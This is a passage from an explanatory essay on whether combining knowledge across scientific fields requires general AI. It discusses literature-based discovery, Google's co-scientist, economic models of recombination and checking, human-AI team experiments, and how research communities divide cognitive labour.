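3. The two sets of papers hardly ever cited each other, and nobody seemed to have proposed the connection between A and C, so Swanson suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's.

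Swanson did much of this by reading, and later developed software for it with the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser. A program can start from a disease, list the terms that appear with it in papers, list the substances that appear with those terms, and remove any substance already mentioned with the disease. It doesn't need general intelligence, and it can connect fields as long as they share some vocabulary.

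However, the number of candidates grows quickly. If a disease has a hundred associated terms and each term has a hundred associated substances, there are 10,000 paths to check. Counting words also reveals little about what the papers found. Swanson noticed the direction of the effects by reading the papers. If fish oil had made blood more viscous, the same words would have occurred together and a simple program would have proposed the same link, even though the oil would probably have made patients worse.

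Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues went further in *Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature* (2019). They trained a small neural network on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly from materials science, to predict which words appear near which others. Training gave each word an embedding, a list of 200 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts got similar lists. They gave the network no chemical information beyond the text. They then ranked materials by how close their embeddings were to the embedding of "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity. A material could rank highly even if no abstract had called it thermoelectric, because its name appeared near the same words as the names of known thermoelectric materials.

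To test the method, they trained it only on abstracts from before a given year and checked which materials researchers studied later. Within five years, researchers studied its top 50 suggestions as thermoelectrics about eight times as often as randomly chosen candidates. The method would have put a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, one of the best thermoelectrics now known, among its top five suggestions about four years before anyone reported it.

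This is good evidence that a narrow tool can propose useful links, but showing that researchers later studied a link is a weaker result than showing that it worked. A tool can also do well on this test by anticipating where a field is already going. Shi and Evans found that this is surprisingly easy. Their model could tell a real new combination of keywords from a random one at least 95% of the time, and the combinations that were easy to predict tended to have less impact. The materials network also stayed mostly within one broad field. Neither method would obviously have led from falling lifts to Riemann's geometry, because the connection was a structural analogy and the two literatures shared little vocabulary.

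### Google's AI co-scientist

A language model can use more of a paper's content than which words occur together. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with several copies of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. A scientist types in a research goal. One copy searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a scientific debate. Another reviews them, using web search to help catch implausible ones. A third compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, as used for chess players, and a fourth revises them. The cycle then repeats.

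Across 203 research goals, the co-scientist's best ratings kept rising as it spent longer on a goal, but it gave those ratings itself. There was little outside evidence of quality. Experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 goals, and the co-scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where chance would give 2.5.

The most famous result from Google's AI co-scientist concerns how DNA spreads between bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can build themselves a protein shell but need a tail from a virus to get into a new cell. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICI could turn up in different species of bacteria, and discovered that it takes tails from many kinds of virus, which lets it enter many kinds of host. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial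 researchers* explains that the team deliberately gave the system a question they had already worked on. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their unpublished answer. The headline of Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* contrasts the system's two days with a decade of laboratory work.

Google told Penadés that it had no access to his unpublished research, and according to a BBC report quoted on Slashdot, nobody had published the hypothesis. But the system had received his team's 2023 paper on how these elements steal tails from viruses. When they published it, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has since said that all the pieces were already in print and that the system put them together.

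The conclusion was therefore new, but the remaining step was fairly short. The elements take tails from viruses, and tails determine which bacteria a virus can enter, so taking a wider range of tails lets the elements enter more species. This argument has the same form as Swanson's, but both of its premises came from research on bacteria and their viruses. It shows that a general-purpose model can recombine published findings, but gives little evidence about joining distant fields. The model may even have benefited from overlooking the limitation that the team had assumed.

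The two-day figure also excludes the time needed for experiments. According to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the team assessed the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses, and some besides the correct one opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories. If the scientists had not already known the answer, they would still have had to test five plausible explanations. Even so, the system ranked the correct one first and gave a mechanism for it, which a list of shared terms would not have provided.

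### Does easier recombination make research bolder?

Suppose AI does make distant fields easier to combine. Companies might still use it for modest improvements, and the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* shows one reason why. Each firm chooses a distance d between the ideas it tries to join. In the version that Bazzichi and colleagues simulate, the basic rate of success falls with distance:

$$p(d) = p_0\exp\left(-\frac{\beta d}{\lambda_0+\lambda\alpha}\right)$$

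Here p₀ is the success rate for the closest ideas, β is how quickly distance makes success harder, λ₀ is people's ability to combine ideas without AI, α is the share of research tasks that AI performs, and λ is how much AI adds. AI helps at every distance, but more with distant combinations. With the paper's main settings, raising α from zero to one half makes success about 1.6 times as likely at distance 1 and about 2.7 times as likely at distance 2.

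A success multiplies the stock of knowledge by

$$Q(d) = 1 + d^{\eta}$$

where η lies between 0 and 1, so going further pays more, but each extra step adds less. The successful firm then earns monopoly profits until a rival's innovation replaces its own. If r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income and H(d) is the rate at which rivals replace it, the firm picks the distance that makes this quantity as large as possible:

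$$\frac{p(d)\,Q(d)}{r + H(d)}$$

The risk of early replacement, H, rises with the distance between fields, d, because a more distant combination opens a new area to everyone, which attracts more rivals. The firm stops at the distance beyond which the extra payoff no longer outweighs the added difficulty and risk.

As AI takes on more tasks, the top of the fraction increasingly favours long distances, but AI also helps rivals, so the bottom grows too. In the main simulation, firms aim further until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and then start to pull back. In another, where distant successes attract rivals more strongly, they start to pull back at about 25%. Even then, knowledge grows faster because small innovations arrive more often, until growth peaks when AI does about 70% of tasks. If the new areas that a success opens don't depend on its distance, firms always aim further as AI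 does more. Bazzichi and colleagues also show that firms aim less far than would be best for society whenever each discovery adds less than about 172% to the stock of knowledge, because they ignore what later researchers gain.

The model assumes that AI helps most with distant ideas and that successes with them are worth more, so it isn't evidence for either claim. Its thresholds come from settings chosen for illustration. The model also doesn't distinguish one general system from many narrow ones, because α measures only how much of the work AI does. Its useful lesson is that people may lack the incentive to combine distant fields, even with a system broad enough to do it.

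### Proposing links and judging them

Gu and Krenn's study gives the best evidence so far on whether proposals are the scarce part of combining distant fields. Their system, SciMuse, picked a concept from each of two researchers' recent work and used GPT-4 to write a proposal for a joint project. In early 2024, 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rated 4,451 of these ideas for interest, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.4 and the most common was 1, though a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5.

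Choosing the pair carefully did not make the ideas more interesting. Ideas from pairs that a separate model predicted would attract many citations had an average interest rating of 2.35, compared with 2.45 for ideas from random pairs and 2.41 for ideas GPT-4 generated without a pair. Interest also fell as the two researchers' fields grew further apart. Distant combinations may produce worse ideas, or people may just prefer ideas close to their own work. The study's design cannot separate these explanations.

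Ranking the ideas afterwards worked better. A small neural network saw only facts about the concepts, such as how well connected they were, and its top choice scored 4 or 5 about half the time. The top choice of GPT-4o, which read the proposals but had no ratings to learn from, did so 46% of the time. Both beat the base rate of about a quarter, but a group leader would still be disappointed about half the time, and interest is a much lower standard than truth. Both models are now old. In a small follow-up with six physicists, GPT-5.2 got high ratings for 32.5% of its ideas, compared with 29.1% for doctoral students who had ten minutes per idea, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

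In drug research, too, there are soon more proposals than anyone can test. Gottweis and colleagues had the co-scientist search 78,200 pairings of 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer. For one type of leukaemia, they gave specialists the thirty top-ranked candidates, and the specialists chose an initial five to test in the laboratory. Several of the system's suggestions killed leukaemia cells in a dish at doses that patients could plausibly receive, though this is still a long way from a treatment. Similarly, studies cited by Bazzichi and colleagues find that AI helps drug companies most where they have enough expertise in the area to weed out false leads.

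Judging ideas seems to be a scarcer ability than proposing them, but it does not always require general intelligence. In materials science, a calculation can estimate how well a candidate will perform, and Tshitoyan and colleagues used one to check their top suggestions. A proof checker serves the same purpose in mathematics. When a quick test like this exists, one narrow system can propose thousands of candidates and another can judge them. Without such a test, a model trained on a wide range of text can rule out many bad ideas, but someone still has to run the experiment. Results for fish oil came only in 1989, when Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues reported a controlled trial with 32 patients. The oil helped people whose Raynaud's had no known cause to tolerate cold for longer, but did not help those whose Raynaud's resulted from another disease.

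## The limits of what one researcher can know and check

Einstein made up for his lack of geometry by asking one friend. The people premise is that human beings cannot connect knowledge in this way at the scale or speed required. If so, asking a friend will no longer be enough, because specialist tools will produce more findings than people can learn about, connect and check. Economists have studied the limits on learning for about two decades, while the limits on checking became urgent more recently, when AI made results easy to produce.

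### The burden of knowledge

Before people can add to a field, they have to learn what is already in it. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009) models how this affects would-be inventors, who each choose how broad an area to study. Broader knowledge lets them do more without help, but learning it takes years they could have spent inventing. As knowledge accumulates, the same breadth takes longer to learn.

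In a simplified version, years of study equal breadth multiplied by depth. Suppose a field takes six years to learn, and its depth then doubles. A newcomer can learn the whole field in twelve years, half of it in six, or two-thirds of it in eight. Inventors therefore start later or know less of the field, and they need more colleagues to fill the gaps. Jones found these trends in US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The average age at first patent rose by roughly 0.6 years per decade, and the number of inventors per patent by about 17% per decade. A measure of specialisation, based on how rarely inventors switched fields between patents, rose by about 6% per decade.

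Other changes could explain the same figures. Universities lengthened their doctorates, for instance, and email made it easier to work in teams. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found a way to separate these causes in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* When the Soviet Union collapsed, a large body of mathematics that had been hidden from the West suddenly became available. Soviet mathematicians had been strong in only some subfields, whereas email reached every subfield. After 1990, teams grew more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong. Mathematicians in those subfields also cited more Soviet papers and became more specialised, as the thesis predicts. This is good evidence that the burden is real, though it comes from one unusual discipline.

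The effect on recombination is larger than the effect on knowledge itself. Someone who masters 50 of a field's 1,000 topics knows 5% of them, but holds only 1,225 of the 499,500 possible pairs:

$$\frac{50 \times 49}{1000 \times 999} \approx 0.25\%$$

If the field grows to 2,000 topics and the researcher still masters 50, the share of topics they know falls by half, to 2.5%, and the share of pairs falls by three-quarters, to about 0.06%. To know 0.25% of pairs again, the researcher would have to master about 100 topics. Even in the original field, they know only about 0.012% of the combinations of three topics.

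These numbers overstate the problem in one respect, since most pairs are worthless and researchers don't choose their topics at random. The model also leaves out ways the burden can shrink. New theories sometimes replace old ones, so astronomy students no longer need to learn the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the planets' motions. Tools can also spare their users from learning some things, as statistical software does for most biologists. Even so, the burden seems to be growing overall. The forum post *against the burden of knowledge* lists further signs of this, including the rising age at which Nobel laureates do their best work.

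### The pivot penalty

A researcher could respond by moving to wherever a new tool has opened up opportunities. Ryan Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how such moves turn out across millions of papers and patents. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 by how much the mix of journals it cited differed from that in the researcher's earlier work. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and at all career stages, and it grew over five decades.

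Researchers may change fields because their old work was going badly, which would produce a penalty even if moving did no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at moves prompted by outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Papers on COVID-19 attracted a lot of attention overall, but those by researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work still did worse than those by researchers who had stayed closer to it.

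In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more study. The reviewer also suggested that changes in what journals prefer, or in when rewards arrive, might explain some of the penalty.

The result seems to conflict with Shi and Evans's finding that researchers who publish in a distant field's journals often produce hits. A likely explanation is that these visitors still rely on their old expertise, while many people who pivot stop using theirs. Consistent with this, Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots made less use of established combinations of knowledge. If so, the penalty is a reason to doubt that one person can keep retraining to follow the tools, but it isn't a reason to doubt that specialists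 can use tools from outside their field.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If the burden of knowledge is growing, each researcher should achieve less. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) reported this pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity, which is the rate of progress in an area divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years. The rate of doubling stayed about the same for decades, but maintaining it came to require 18 times as much research as in 1971, according to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of about 6.8% a year according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an early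 version of the paper. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in other areas, including crop yields and medicine.

They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which treats all researchers as equally able. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2025) argue that the people who are best at research tend to go into it first, so rapid expansion lowers the average ability of researchers. If chip research employed 18 times as many people but the average newcomer achieved half as much as the pioneers, its effective workforce would have grown about ninefold. Some of the apparent decline in research productivity would then come from researchers' lower average ability rather than from ideas becoming harder to find.

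Teresa Fort and coauthors dispute the decline more directly. Using more than four decades of data on US firms' research spending, patents and growth, they found that firms were getting at least as many ideas for each dollar of research as before, and that each idea still contributed about as much to a firm's growth. But growth had slowed for all firms, whether or not they had new ideas. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because firms can file more of them for smaller advances, but the stable link between ideas and growth partly answers that objection. EIG, a US think tank, suggests that growth may have slowed because the population is ageing or because good ideas now spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest.

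These explanations have different implications for AI. If each researcher knows too little, a system that has read everything could help a great deal. If there are too few able researchers, Amodei's country of geniuses would help even if each genius were a specialist. But if Fort and coauthors are right, many more ideas might add little to growth, whether people or AI produce them.

Jones suggested in 2025 that AI's ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may let it overcome the limits of human creativity. The examples, however, are narrow tools. One is GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that proposes new materials, and another plans the chain of reactions needed to make a chemical. Both search more combinations than a chemist could, but neither contains knowledge from outside its domain. The burden of knowledge is therefore an argument for machines that combine a lot of knowledge, but those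 machines need not be general.

### Do people make AI better or worse?

Researchers who cannot learn a field could still use the output of a tool that has mastered it, and experiments can test whether they use it well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The paper compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

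On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with an effect size of -0.23. Combinations did worse than the better of the two on decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options. They did slightly better on tasks such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance.

Which of the two was stronger made a big difference. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 above what people managed alone. When the AI was better, adding people lowered it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the pattern clearly, because it used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

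| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, and that people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments.

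In chess, the role of people shrank as machines improved, even though the task stayed the same. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, played a match in which both sides could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, and Kasparov credited the win to their skill at managing the machines. Engines have since become so strong that a person usually has little to add. At the top of correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, almost every game is now a draw.

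This seems to count against the idea that people can manage a set of powerful tools, but the experiments cover only tasks that a person and an AI can each attempt alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that they excluded tasks that neither can do without the other, and much of science is like that. Biologists can't predict thousands of protein structures by hand, for example, and they still have to run experiments because AlphaFold can't. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

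Newer work repeats the main finding but is more encouraging. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the minority of results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

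Participants in the older experiments also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In a typical experiment, participants completed one session of about 30 trials and never found out whether they had been right. Among experiments in which the AI explained its answers, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.31 without feedback, but tended to do better by about 0.3 with it. No experiment varied the feedback, so this comparison is only suggestive. Scientists use a tool for years, which should help them learn its weaknesses, as long as they eventually find out which of its answers were wrong.

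People can also contribute without deciding whether to trust a machine. A study described in Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* pooled diagnoses that doctors and AI models had made for more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because people and models made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. So even an AI that is better on average than any doctor can benefit from a doctor's opinion, if someone combines the opinions well.

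### Checking as the scarce step

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking what AI produces will limit economic growth more than any shortage of intelligence. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on people:

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. With the same expert, a task costs 365 times as much to check if its result takes a year to emerge instead of a day. A longer wait costs more because the expert remains responsible for any undiscovered error. More experienced experts see problems earlier but also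 charge more.

Catalini and colleagues expect a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can realistically check. Experts learn partly by doing junior work, which AI is taking over, so there may be fewer experts later. Using one AI to check another is risky because both may miss the same errors.

The model is theoretical, and part of its conclusion follows from its definitions. A check that someone has turned into a measurement, such as an automatic test of a program, is classed in the model as ordinary work that a machine can do, so the checking that remains is human almost by definition. The practical question is how much will remain, and the example of mathematics suggests that the amount could shrink quickly. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) describes OpenAI's October release as the largest demonstration so far of machine checking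 for claims that nobody had checked by hand. Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so the paper proposes that a researcher approve each assumption before an AI carries out the rest of the reasoning.

Human checking is already under pressure in academic publishing. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that submissions to Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. On one large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review a paper in 2018 and 22% in 2024. In a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. That is a substantial loss of time, but most respondents still kept at least three-quarters of what they saved.

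Achim's own contribution is a model of how making research easier to produce could reduce the amount of reliable knowledge. Ambitious papers used to take so much work that weaker researchers were discouraged from attempting them, so editors could treat ambition as a sign of quality. AI reduces that work. To keep the sign useful, editors have to demand still more ambitious papers, which take longer to review. Eventually reviewers spend a growing share of their time on weaker papers and respond by reviewing less. Beyond some point, further progress in AI can lower the total amount of knowledge that reviewers confirm. This does not happen if editors can see quality directly, and better tools for checking also ease the problem. The model does not include an estimate of how close science is to that point.

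*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes one such tool, in which an AI searches a solution for mistakes and an expert judges what it finds. The approach is based on the idea that finding a mistake means searching the whole solution, while judging a suspected mistake means looking at one place. This saves expert time on wrong answers, but when the AI finds no mistake, the expert still does not know whether the answer is right.

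People can also check a result without understanding it. The Riemann proof, for instance, is far too long for anyone to read. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that results nobody can explain are like an archive of correct findings, and that they add to human understanding only when people can explain and build on them. It accepts that researchers might skip understanding when a faster result would save many lives. A patient can benefit from a drug that works for unknown reasons, so a lack of human understanding limits science as a human activity more than it limits cures.

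### How biologists found a link between sperm and egg

In one discovery about fertilisation, people integrated a narrow tool's output with little difficulty. Biologists had known for years that sperm need certain proteins, including Izumo1 and Spaca6, to join with an egg, but not how these proteins worked together. Victoria Deneke and colleagues (2024), in *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, looked for proteins that bind to these using AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold that predicts how several proteins fit together. It predicted that a third protein, Tmem81, would form a complex with Izumo1 and Spaca6.

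The team then found in the laboratory that male zebrafish and mice need Tmem81 to be fertile. The three proteins interacted in zebrafish sperm, and the human versions interacted in a test tube. In zebrafish, the complex also forms the site where an egg protein called Bouncer attaches. Mammals use a different egg protein, Juno, so the work connected mechanisms in fish and mammals that had looked separate.

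The problem suited this approach because Deneke and colleagues already knew two of the three proteins and could start the search from them. AlphaFold-Multimer gave them predicted structures with confidence scores, so they could narrow down the candidates before doing any experiments. They could then remove the gene for Tmem81 and see whether the animals could still reproduce. In this case, a narrow tool reduced how much the researchers needed to know, because they could use its predictions without becoming experts in protein structure prediction.

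The division of labour also differed from that in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. The biologists supplied the question, the animals and the tests, while AlphaFold-Multimer supplied a prediction of how proteins fit together that none of them could have made alone. They did not need to outguess the program.

The same approach would be harder with a hundred promising complexes, or with a prediction about ageing that took decades to test. Each complex would need its own experiments. More scientists and laboratories could share that work, and an AI that designed the experiments might waste fewer of them, but genetically altered mice would still take months to breed.

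## How research communities combine knowledge no member holds

Deneke and colleagues used AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions without being experts in predicting protein structures. Science as a whole depends on researchers using results from outside their own expertise. No living person understands all of physics or all of medicine, yet scientists combine the findings of thousands of specialists into working instruments and drugs. Combining knowledge may therefore not require an AI that understands every field.

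How far this rebuttal goes depends on how communities combine knowledge, and on how much general ability each member must bring.

### Fixing a ship's position

The best-known study of a group that thinks together took place on a warship. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, describes how the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier brought it through San Diego harbour. In Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996) on the book, Charles Bazerman sets out the routine, which up to ten people repeat about every three minutes:

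1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them and read the compass bearing of each.
2. They call the numbers over an intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark at the reported bearing. The ship must lie on every line, so its position is in the small triangle where the three lines cross.
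4. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team compares the position with this and other readings.

The plotter can work out the ship's position without seeing land, using bearings from sailors who don't need to know where the ship is. Much of the knowledge is in the chart and the instruments, which people refined over centuries. Hutchins calls this distributed cognition, meaning thinking that a group and its tools do together. He argues that a group can therefore have abilities that nobody could predict from those of its members. The separation between jobs can be extreme. On another ship, a chief boiler technician told Hutchins that in 21 years he had never been on deck when a ship entered or left port.

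### Trusting what others have checked

The plotter has to trust numbers that someone else read. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that most scientific knowledge works this way. A person can have good reason to believe a claim without having any evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that someone else does.

Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived "charmed" particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events involving these particles, of which 37 passed all their checks. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the community knows them and no individual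 does.

In 2015 the teams behind ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson. The paper had 5,154 authors, and its list of names and institutions was longer than the article. The teams combined four measurements, two from each detector, and determined the mass to within about 0.2%.

Hardwig adds that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A prediction from a narrow AI tool can be a link in that chain if someone has tested the tool, as happened with AlphaFold in the CASP contests. Users don't have to understand the tool, but they need a record of how often it is right.

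Researchers need more than trust to work out which results fit together or deserve attention. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Giving each helper a separate share of the pieces would fail, because few pieces in any share would fit together. The helpers do far better if they work in sight of one another, so that everyone can respond whenever someone fits a piece.

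Polanyi also explains how scientists can share standards when each understands only a tiny part of science. They can judge work somewhat outside their own field, so their areas of competence overlap. A chain of these overlaps links astronomy to medicine, although no astronomer can judge medical research.

He thought a central director would reduce the group's ability to that of one person. That seems too strong, since the Higgs measurement took extensive central planning. His argument also depends on the director having human limits, so it does not show that a machine able to follow every field would do badly.

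### Why some scientists should use the worse method

Scientists who all understand a problem may still all choose the same way to attack it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays, and they still have not found the structure. The story alludes to DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick found its structure in 1953 by building models, though they also relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data.

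In one version of Kitcher's model, n scientists using method i succeed with probability

$$p_i(n) = P_i\left(1-e^{-kn}\right)$$

Here Pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k is how quickly extra workers help. Each new scientist adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two probabilities. With N scientists in total, the best number to put on method 1 is

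$$n^* = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln(P_1/P_2)}{2k}$$

Suppose there are 20 scientists, with P₁ = 0.6, P₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1. The formula gives about 13.5.

| Scientists on method 1 | Scientists on method 2 | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 51.9% |
| 18 | 2 | 55.5% |
| 13 | 7 | 58.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 56.9% |
| 0 | 20 | 25.9% |

Method 1 is twice as promising as method 2, but the twentieth scientist to join method 1 adds only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the first scientist on method 2.

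Kitcher suggests that less noble motives may help. Suppose the solver wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the solver. If all 20 scientists use method 1, each has a 2.59% chance of winning, while one who switches to method 2 has a 2.85% chance. One scientist therefore switches. A second can then also improve their chance by switching, but a third can't. The community ends up with 18 scientists on method 1 and 2 on method 2, which achieves about half of the possible gain without anyone planning it.

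This works only if scientists know what the others are doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, and varied how many colleagues' choices each could see. Many chose the harder project when they could see everyone's choices, but none did when they could see only about an eighth of them. A shared register of projects could supply much of the missing information without being intelligent. But the scientists in these models also know how promising each project is, which would be hard to learn from a register.

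### Measurements of groups

Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) tested whether some groups do well on many kinds of task, just as some people do well on most mental tests. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation. This factor was only weakly related to the members' average or highest intelligence. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking.

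Others have challenged this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found that members' IQs explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and doubted that there was a single common factor. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies covering more than 5,000 people. They found the factor again, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Good organisation probably makes up for some lack of individual ability, but these groups worked briefly on set tasks, which is very different from carrying out a research programme.

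Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied team size using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored a paper as disruptive if later work cited it without citing the papers it built on. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas. Critics note that the score depends on citation habits, including how many references papers list. If the pattern is real, bringing more knowledge together in one large team does not always help, and a community needs both small and large teams.

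General-purpose models seem to be changing how research teams divide their work. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) examined 117,211 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* that list who did what. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the number of people contributing to each task fell below its earlier trend, and researchers took on a narrower range of tasks. The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together. The models may be letting specialists manage with less help from colleagues, rather than turning them into generalists. But the study compares periods, so something else that changed after 2022 could be responsible.

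AI can also do a little of the work that connects researchers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 31,020 draft papers that had appeared online. For about half of the papers, the researchers sent their authors AI-written feedback by email. Revisions over the next month rose by 12.55%, but so few authors revise in any month that this meant about one extra revision per 200 papers. Some authors clearly used the comments, though more revisions do not necessarily mean better papers.

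### AI tools and the range of topics

Kitcher worried that individually sensible choices can leave a community too concentrated. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* that AI tools may have this effect. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and found about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.37 years sooner.

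To measure breadth, the researchers converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lay close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its furthest paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for batches of AI papers than for other batches. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests less exchange among people working on related problems. The amount of data available best predicted where scientists used AI.

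The 4.63% figure compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so it does not mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics. Any specialised method will cluster where it works well, as electron microscopy does. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Narrowing would become a serious problem if scientists abandoned other topics to work where AI is useful, and the large career rewards give them a reason to do so.

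Other evidence is mixed. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, analysed 227 million works and also found AI-based research concentrated in a few topics, many of them close to computer science. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and have more impact, especially when researchers adapt AI to their field instead of importing it unchanged. These findings can both be true, because a hundred papers about proteins can each contain a new combination of ideas.

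Most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' data was conventional machine learning, which is usually narrow, so the result may seem to favor broader systems. Models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues describe, give this some support. In these models, AI of limited or moderate ability makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists stay there, and only very capable AI leads them to more novel research. But funders could also counter the concentration by paying for work on neglected topics and for collecting new kinds of data.

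### Every member is a general intelligence

The sailors, physicists and chemists in these examples all have general intelligence. A sailor whose job is to read bearings can also notice that the recorder misheard a number, or take over from someone who falls ill. So the examples show that a group can combine knowledge without any one member understanding all of it, but not that narrow systems could do this without people.

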